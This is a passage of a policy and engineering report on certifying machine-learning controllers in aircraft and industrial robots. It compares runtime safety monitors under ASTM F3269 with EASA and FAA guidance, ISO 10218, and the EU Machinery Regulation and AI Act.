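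Bezzecchi and colleagues list runtime monitors among the emerging methods that EASA is exploring as acceptable means of compliance, alongside formal analysis of neural networks. Where nobody can fully explain a model's internal logic, EASA expects additional safety measures for the remaining risk. The monitor therefore covers the risk that remains after the developer has assured the data, the training and the finished model.

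In June, EASA (2026) released the proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper for comment until 12 August. The non-binding document includes reinforcement learning and extends the guidance to Level 3, advanced automation, in which the human may be remote or absent. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blogger's summary of the opening chapters, describes AI assurance and the reduction of remaining safety risks as separate parts of the framework. For operations without a human in the loop, EASA describes an independent "operational oversight system" that would monitor the operation in place of a person.

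Such a system sounds close to F3269's safety monitor, but it would replace the human supervisor, and the developer would still have to assure the learned part. The same summary describes a one-level reduction for an AI system that makes operations safer overall, with a floor and an exclusion for the most catastrophic failures. This reduction depends on the system's benefit to safety, so a developer could not get it just by adding a monitor.

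EASA gives more credit for checking the output of software tools on the ground than for monitoring commands in flight. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) suggests that an AI tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. For example, an engineer who uses a language model to draft a test plan can review every line before using it. A monitor in flight has a fraction of a second to check a command, and it checks only whether the command crosses a limit. This is usually not the full verification EASA seems to intend, since a safe command can still be wrong.

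### The FAA's roadmap and research

The FAA has started with individual projects. The first that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, using a small neural network in place of a slower conventional calculation. The function is at level D because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins gave the FAA details of the network, the training data, the operating conditions and the test results, and the two agreed on a means of compliance in an issue paper. The FAA did not reduce the requirements for the network even though it was only one component of the software.

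The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, proposes starting with low-risk functions and moving to higher-risk ones. It gives priority to "learned" systems, which stay fixed in service, over "learning" systems, which keep changing. The agency thought that harmonised methods for high-criticality learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. Learning systems, such as the autopilot in F3269's appendix, need more research.

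In the roadmap, run-time assurance is a research topic, with three questions for anyone who proposes it:

- Did the designers build the evaluation model correctly?
- If the backup can guarantee safe performance, why is it not the primary system?
- How confident can an authority be in that guarantee?

The second question usually has a good answer, which is that the backup does less. An F-16's automatic pull-up avoids the ground but can't fly the mission, and a drone that can only turn back can't deliver its cargo. This answer is weaker for the Boeing taxiing system, whose monitors estimate the same distance as the neural network. The other two questions are harder because the whole safety argument depends on the parts they concern. Answering them would mean covering the aircraft model behind the trigger threshold, the sensors, and the range of situations from which the recovery works.

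The roadmap also limits easy upgrades, one of the main attractions of run-time assurance. Each new version of a learned system has to go through safety assurance again, and the effort this takes limits how often a developer can update it. But the FAA wants assurance methods whose effort is proportionate to the revision, so a developer could argue that a guard justifies a lighter review.

The FAA is also studying an approach called Overarching Properties, which requires a structured argument instead of a fixed list of tasks. The developer must show that the specification captures what people want from the system (intent), that the system meets the specification (correctness), and that anything else it does is harmless (innocuity). The FAA regards innocuity as the largest challenge for AI. A monitor helps with innocuity because it can contain unforeseen behaviour, but it does little to show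 that a controller does its job well, which falls under correctness.

*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) covers a project that ran from September 2021 to September 2024. It assesses run-time assurance as one way to reduce risk, together with contingency management, the planning of what an aircraft does when something goes wrong. It still recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI, which would probably be unnecessary if a monitor could replace evidence about the model. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, July 2026) applies Overarching Properties to a runway-alignment system at level A. The FAA sponsored that work, but the report does not commit the agency to approving such a system.

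According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is also concerned that the draft joint standard concentrates on the development process and includes too little on testing the finished model. The agency wants requirements and evidence on measurable properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, its sensitivity to small changes in input and its behaviour outside its intended conditions. A monitor could help with the last of these by detecting unfamiliar inputs, but it would not change the model's expected error or sensitivity.

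| Guidance | Learning it covers | What a monitor does |
|---|---|---|
| ARP6983/ED-324, draft | Frozen models from supervised learning, up to level C | Adds to evidence about the model |
| NPA 2025-07, proposal | Supervised and unsupervised learning | Adds to it |
| EASA's Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Reinforcement learning as well | Adds to it, and may stand in for a human supervisor |
| FAA roadmap, 2024 | Frozen models first | Undecided, a research topic |
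| FAA report, June 2026 | Machine learning in general | Reduces risk, but new standards are still needed |

### The nearest path to approval, or a supplement

Engineers who favour monitors, including Hobbs and Li, argue that they can already build a conventional guard to level A under DO-178C, whereas no standard exists for a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and none seems likely before 2027. ASTM supports their view by presenting run-time assurance as an alternative to design-time assurance. The argument is strong for a function whose dangers can be expressed as a few measurable limits.

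Other researchers treat the monitor as one of several layers of assurance. He and Schumann studied a drone that uses a camera and a neural network to follow the centre of a runway. They combined a monitoring architecture with an analysis of the network against EASA's objectives for machine learning. The analysis can show in which conditions the network performs poorly, so engineers can improve it or restrict its use. The monitor then has to intervene less often, so its reliability requirement can be less strict.

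The two camps disagree mostly about functions that an aircraft cannot safely lose. If a small drone over empty fields can land whenever its controller behaves unsafely, evidence of how well the controller flies matters more to the drone's owner than to the public. A learned system that lands airliners in fog needs that evidence even with a level A guard, because a guard that often interrupted landings would itself be a hazard.

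Authorities currently take the second view, and the credit would make little difference for the smallest aircraft anyway. The FAA suggests that level D may be enough for a system whose failure could make a small drone lose control, and Dmitriev and colleagues have proposed a way to bring a frozen network to level D without a guard. The credit would help most on an airliner, where it could lower the required level from A to C, but authorities are most cautious there. The most likely first case is probably an aircraft in between, such as a large cargo drone that stays over thinly populated land and can always end its flight there.

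## Carrying the method over to robot certification

Robot makers can already run a learned policy behind certified safety functions, which aircraft makers are still seeking permission to do. The program that directs an industrial robot does not need a safety rating, so the packing arm can do so today. The open questions for robots are how well those safety functions meet F3269's standards and which of their gaps the aviation method could fill.

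### What the robot standards certify

ISO 10218 has two parts, and ISO revised both in 2025. The first part, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, covers the robot alone, which ISO treats as an incomplete machine. The second covers the finished application, including the gripper, the goods and the equipment around the bench. A specialist company called an integrator usually assembles the application.

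Part 1 includes these safety functions:

| Safety function | What it does |
|---|---|
| Speed limit monitoring | Stops the robot if it moves too fast |
| Software-based limiting | Keeps the robot inside a set space |
| Speed and separation monitoring | Stops the robot if it is too close to a person for its speed |
| Power and force limiting | Allows contact, but limits how hard the robot can press or strike |
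| Monitored standstill | Checks that a stopped robot with live motors does not move |
| Stopping time and distance limiting | Keeps the robot from moving in a way that would make its stop too long |
| Restart interlock and reset | Prevents the robot from restarting too early |

F3269 requires a designer to measure every delay and allow for it. The robot's stopping-time limit goes further by enforcing the delay that the separation formula assumes.

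Power and force limiting uses a different calculation. As *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, explains, ISO/TS 15066 relates the robot's permitted speed to limits on force and pressure, using the effective mass, the contact area and the stiffness of the body part. In the simplest version, the energy of the impact, ½μv², goes into compressing the flesh, which stores F²/2k. The greatest permitted speed is then

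v = F/√(μk),

where F is the force limit, k is the stiffness and μ is the combined effective mass of the robot and the body part. Suppose the arm's effective mass is 12 kilograms, a hand weighs 0.6 kilograms and has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, and the limit for a brief knock is 280 newtons. The arm may then move at about 1.35 m/s. If the hand is against the bench and cannot move away, the full 12 kilograms count. With a limit of 140 newtons for squeezing, the speed falls to about 0.15 m/s, before allowing for the push of the motors. The integrator therefore has to know where the arm could trap a hand, which is hard to predict when a learned policy chooses the path.

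Under ISO 13849-1, the performance level of these functions depends on the circuit's structure, the average time before its parts fail dangerously, the share of those failures that its self-tests detect, and its resistance to causes that disable both channels at once. Designers score this resistance with a checklist, on which a design needs at least 65 points to pass. The checklist takes far less work than aviation's analysis of shared causes, but is probably less likely to reveal an unexpected cause.

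*Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* gives reference figures for an emergency stop. The parts that detect the button press have 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous failures per hour, and the safety controller has 5 × 10⁻⁹. Together they use about 6% of the 10⁻⁷ allowed at level e, leaving the rest for the switches that cut the power. Ordinary certified components can therefore make a guard's hardware very reliable.

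The 2025 edition also sorts robots into two classes. According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, robots too weak to pose a significant hazard are in Class I and usually need only level b. The packing arm, like most industrial robots, is in Class II. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, published by the robot-controls maker KEBA, reports that a Class II design may still use level d or an equivalent grade under another standard, for example with fewer than 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour. A weak arm holding a box cutter could still be in Class I, so the integrator has to identify the hazard from the blade when assessing the application.

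### How free the task program is

ISO defines a robot application as a machine that includes its task program, so an integrator who follows the definition has to consider what the program makes the arm do. ISO also dropped the term "collaborative robot", because the same arm can be safe beside a person in one application and dangerous in another.

An integrator can check an ordinary robot program by running the sequence and watching it, but a learned policy may behave differently the next time. *ROBOGATE* (2026), which proposes a test for robot policies, finds that ISO 10218 and ISO/TS 15066 give limited guidance on validating such policies. *ARC* (2026) argues that robot standards cover physical matters such as collision forces and stops, but not whether a robot recognises the limits of its authority or knows when to refuse an instruction.

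European law treats the program similarly. Under the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), a machine counts as complete even if it still lacks the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw. That makes sense when the manufacturer can describe the machine's behaviour in advance, but a foreseen application is harder to define for a general-purpose policy that takes instructions in plain language.

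### F3269's parts on the packing arm

The packing arm already has most of the parts of an RTA system. Some of them are stronger than F3269 requires.

| F3269 | Packing arm under robot rules | Compared with F3269 |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Learned policy without a performance level | Equivalent |
| Safety monitor | Certified monitoring of speed and separation | Equivalent for these two hazards |
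| Switch | Safety controller that can stop the arm whatever the policy commands | Equivalent |
| Trigger threshold | Distance from a prescribed formula | Stronger, since F3269 prescribes no formula |
| Delays | Prescribed measurement of stopping time and distance | Stronger |
| Failure of the guard | Two channels, and a stop if they disagree | Stronger |
| Input manager | Comparison of each sensor's two channels | Weaker |
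| Recovery functions | Protective stop | Weaker, with no alternative |
| Return to the complex function | Interlock and reset | Weaker, with no check on the policy |
| Coverage | Hazards listed in a risk assessment | Missing as a stated set of conditions |

**Data checks.** Comparing two channels catches a broken encoder but not a wrong setting. ISO 10218-1 has sections on setting the payload, because the load affects how the arm moves and stops. A programmer who writes "pick up the bottle" knows the bottle's weight, but a learned policy may pick up something heavier than anyone expected. If the extra load cut the braking rate from 3.33 to 2.5 m/s², the arm would need 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 m/s instead of 0.3, and the separation distance would grow from 1.09 to 1.30 metres. An input manager could compare the payload setting with the torque the motors need to hold the load, and slow the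 arm if the two disagree. This check would be cheap to borrow from aviation because many arms already measure motor current or torque.

An integrator's risk assessment normally lists each hazard and the measure against it. Applying F3269 would add to that list the conditions in which both the monitor and the recovery work. For the packing arm, this would expose the gaps in protection against force, dropped glass and knives shown in the earlier hazard table. The factory would also know which changes, such as new goods or a bench with a higher shelf, take the arm outside its assessed conditions.

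The most valuable second recovery for this arm would be the short retreat, described earlier, that frees a trapped hand. ISO 10218-1 covers moving a robot without drive power, so somebody could push the arm away after a stop, but an automatic retreat would be faster. The manufacturer would have to certify the retreat's direction and distance, because moving the wrong way could crush the hand further. The arm could retreat by retracing its recorded path, which seems simple enough for a safety controller to check.

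**Return of control.** After a stop, the humanoid cell in the Siemens study stays still until an operator clears the cause and confirms a restart on a screen. That is sensible for a robot that people rarely approach, but if the packing worker triggers 40 stops an hour and each manual restart takes 20 seconds, the arm loses over 13 minutes an hour. With an automatic restart that takes 3 seconds, it loses 2 minutes. F3269 is little help here because its advice against rapid switching is optional. A robot rule would need its own conditions, such as the wider restart distance and the clearing of queued movements described earlier.

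### Learned task controllers and learned safety components

A mistake by the packing policy matters only if the guard fails to contain it. If the manufacturer adds a neural network that finds hands and stops the arm, a mistake by that network is a failure of the guard. Standards bodies and lawmakers treat the two cases differently.

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to design safety functions. The packing arm as described has conventional safety functions around an AI controller, as in F3269. Adding the hand detector would put AI inside the safety function.

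TR 5469 is a technical report, so it sets no requirements. Its successor, TS 22440, keeps the same scope, according to BSI, and covers all types of AI, with specific material on machine learning. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes the second part of TS 22440 as guidance. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples of application and was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. Until ISO and IEC publish the series, a robot maker has little to cite when claiming that a learned detector meets a performance level.

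The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive. Some categories of product need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised for the task. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories for which this is compulsory, including safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning. The packing arm's parts fall under different procedures:

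| Part | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Learned packing policy | The manufacturer assesses the arm itself, since industrial robots are not on the list |
| Conventional scanner that detects people | The manufacturer may assess it if it follows harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements, and otherwise needs a notified body |
| Self-evolving hand detector that stops the arm | Notified body |

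Harmonised standards are those the EU has listed as a way to show that a product meets the law. If the manufacturer builds the hand detector into the arm, the notified body assesses only the detector.

A hand detector whose developers freeze its weights before delivery does not obviously "evolve". Intertek (2025), a testing company, reads the phrase as including most trained models, even those that stop learning before delivery. Intertek sells assessments, so it gains from a broad reading, and the regulation's references to a "learning phase" suggest that lawmakers also had continued change in mind. For a hand detector, the dispute makes little difference at present, because the manufacturer would need a notified body on either reading. A frozen network that detects people would still be a protective device, and EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by a French organisation that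 follows occupational risks in Europe, reports that no harmonised machinery standards on AI are available yet.

The reading matters more for the packing policy. Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must not act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Certified position limits can easily enforce the movement space. But the arm's safety system cannot detect whether the policy is still packing or has started to cut open boxes, so the manufacturer would have to show by other means that the policy keeps to its task.

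Two further rules fit run-time assurance well. Errors in the control logic must not lead to hazardous situations, and a guard that contains the policy's errors is a natural way to comply. The manufacturer must also set the limits of the safety functions during its risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change them in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Similarly, under F3269 only the monitor may set the switch.

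The law may discourage manufacturers from adding some useful protection. The humanoid cell has an onboard obstacle stop based on a laser sensor, which the Siemens engineers leave out of their safety argument because nobody has certified it. A robot maker could likewise add a learned hand detector without relying on it in the safety argument. But the regulation defines a safety function partly by whether its failure could increase a risk. An extra detector might meet that definition, and the manufacturer would then need a notified body for a feature it could have left out. Guidance exempting detectors that can only slow or stop the machine would remove this problem, provided the certified functions were sufficient without them.

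### The AI Act after the 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act imposes strict requirements on high-risk AI, including some AI used as a safety component of a product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the act with effect from 27 July 2026. Under its explanatory text, a system intended only to automate a task does not fulfil a safety function.

Read literally, the new definition could include the packing policy. A component is a safety component if it fulfils a safety function, meaning that its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, or if its failure endangers people, whatever its purpose. A policy that swings a box cutter endangers the worker. The explanatory text suggests that the policy is not a safety component, and the manufacturer has a good argument that the certified guard prevents the policy's failure from endangering anyone. But that argument holds only for the hazards the guard covers,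 which at present don't include the box cutter. The Machinery Regulation's own definition causes less trouble because it excludes components that the machine needs in order to function.

The amendment also took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Regulation could therefore apply for more than 18 months after January 2027 without the detailed AI requirements. Until the EU has machinery standards for AI, a manufacturer may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act.

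*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as having moved. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects that the change removes safety components in machinery from binding obligations designed for AI. EUROGIP takes a middle position, that the result will depend on what the Commission writes. Aviation has a comparable arrangement, in which aviation rules must take the AI Act's requirements into account but the existing authorities remain in charge. Keeping machinery rules in one place seems sensible, since an inspector has to judge the detector and the stop together. Social Europe's objection would be much stronger if the Commission missed its deadline.

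### Who checks the result

Even identical technical rules would work differently in the two industries, because the institutions around them differ.

| | Airliner | Packing arm |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | An authority certifies the type before it enters service | The manufacturer or integrator declares conformity |
| People near the machine | Trained crew in command, passengers in their seats | A worker who doesn't control the arm |
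| After an accident | Independent investigation, and orders that bind every operator | Corrective action by the seller, and national injury statistics |
| Copies of a design | Often hundreds or thousands, nearly identical | Many identical arms, but often one workcell of each layout |

For most machines, the manufacturer writes the declaration of conformity and takes responsibility for it. The maker of a robot arm may declare only that its incomplete machine is fit to be built into another, which leaves the integrator responsible for the whole. No outside party has to check the separation distance before work starts. In aviation, the authority must agree to the certification plan, although that did not stop Boeing from underestimating how serious an MCAS failure would be. An outside reviewer is most useful for the coverage table, where a manufacturer can easily miss a hazard.

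Aviation's type certification rules also apply to later changes. Under the European Union's machinery rules, whoever makes a "substantial modification" becomes the manufacturer and must assess the machine again. A modification is substantial only if the manufacturer did not plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it requires certain new protective measures, such as a protective device that makes it necessary to change the safety control system. If a factory installed a policy that handled knives and the only new protection needed was a fixed fence, the change might not qualify, because the fence may not affect that system. A robot maker could also keep regular policy updates outside the definition by describing them in advance. It would still have to assess their hazards, but it would have more freedom to change the policy than aviation rules allow.

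Robot rules depend less on human training than aviation rules do. A safety pilot can take over, and the Lufthansa crew found a solution with help from the ground, but the packing worker can do little more than press the emergency stop. ISO 10218 at least assumes that he is an adult working where the public has no access. It excludes service robots, household products, healthcare robots and robots that lift people. A child reaching toward a kitchen robot is therefore outside its scope, and a guard designed around an adult's walking speed and arm length would need new assumptions to protect that child.

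### Learning from accidents

The Qantas accident investigators could draw on 28 million flight hours, and after the Lufthansa incident EASA made Airbus's new procedure mandatory the next day. Robot makers have no comparable source of information about other makers' arms, and no authority has the same routine for correcting every arm of a type.

Machinery law has some equivalents. Sellers must correct, withdraw or recall an unsafe machine and inform the authorities if it presents a risk. For at least ten years, they must be able to identify the businesses they bought a machine from and supplied it to. But a robot arm may pass from one factory to another, and these records would not show which policy it runs now.

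The Commission uses accident data to decide which machines need stricter assessment. Member states had to send their first reports by 20 July 2025 and must report again every five years. The *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from an April 2026 meeting of the EU's expert group on machinery, describe a study that draws on data from member states, other databases, interviews and a survey of manufacturers and notified bodies. The survey was to stay open until May. The source data had problems, including inconsistent national figures, limited detail and varying reporting methods, so the study harmonised the data and added complementary datasets. An injury count can't show whether a protective stop came too late unless somebody also recorded the arm's speed, the worker's distance and the software version.

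The Machinery Regulation will require software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines to keep data on their safety decisions for one year. These records are close to what an investigator would want, but the law requires them only so that a manufacturer can demonstrate conformity when an authority asks. It does not create a shared collection that other manufacturers could learn from. Aviation's practice of publishing investigations would be a better model, at least for serious injuries and for cases where a guard failed to act.

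### Proposals so far, and the objections

Few proposals apply F3269 itself to robotics. *Gated Uncertainty-Aware Runtime Dual Invariants for Neural Signal-Controlled Robotics* (2025) cites it alongside ISO 10218, ISO/TS 15066 and a medical software standard. Most researchers borrow one part of the method or arrive at a similar design by starting from machinery practice.

The Siemens engineers put a Unitree G1 humanoid in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell with a certified safety chain: a light curtain across the open side, a safety controller and a protected wireless link. They could account for every step until the stop command left the safety controller. The robot's own computer, which has no safety rating, then had to pass the command to an uncertified balancing policy. The engineers claim no performance level for the complete stop. Their study is a useful example of how to apply F3269's rule that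 all the guarding parts need assurance, because they identified exactly which part lacks it.

*ROBOGATE* concentrates on the policy instead. It searches for the conditions in which a policy begins to fail, applies pass marks derived from industrial safety standards, and fits a statistical model that an integrator can use to set operating limits. This testing would strengthen the weakest requirement in F3269, which only recommends testing the complex function. The limits would still be based on samples, so they can reduce how often the guard has to act but cannot replace it.

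*ARC* proposes a three-layer governance scheme for deployed robots, drawing partly on research into run-time assurance. According to the paper, buyers such as hospitals have no transferable certificate for how a robot handles its authority and ambiguous instructions. Such a certificate would help them, but it would probably rest on tests of the policy, because this kind of judgement is harder to reduce to a measured limit than speed or distance.

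Manufacturers have a reason to resist more rules. According to the survey *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026), people in industry note that overly cautious stops reduce efficiency. Extra monitors would reduce it further if each could only stop the arm. The objection is weaker against a limiter or a short retreat because either could keep the arm working through events that now stop it.

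Cost is a harder problem, because so many workcells are unique. The safety argument that Rowanhill and colleagues wrote for a neural network on an aircraft requires 51 pieces of evidence. Suppose a similar argument for a robot costs 2 million euros. Spread over 10,000 identical arms, it adds 200 euros to each, but no factory would pay 2 million for one bench. The arm's manufacturer should therefore certify the reusable parts once, such as the payload check and the retreat, and leave the integrator to enter distances and fill in the coverage table. The division between the two parts of ISO 10218 already supports this. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new Part 2 sets out many more safety functions than the old one, and that manufacturers must explain to integrators how to use their robots' safety functions with added equipment, such as a moving base. Small integrators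 would still need training to judge coverage well.

The lack of data is partly a choice. Aircraft rarely need rescue, whereas a thousand packing arms that each stopped 40 times an hour over two eight-hour shifts would make 640,000 protective stops a day. Each stop could show whether the arm came to rest within the distance the formula assumed. Within weeks the manufacturer would have more examples of successful recovery than the F-16's developers collected in years. Nearly all the stops would be routine, so they would provide little evidence about a hand hidden behind a cardboard flap, but they would quickly reveal worn brakes, an overloaded gripper or a policy update that had doubled the number of stops.
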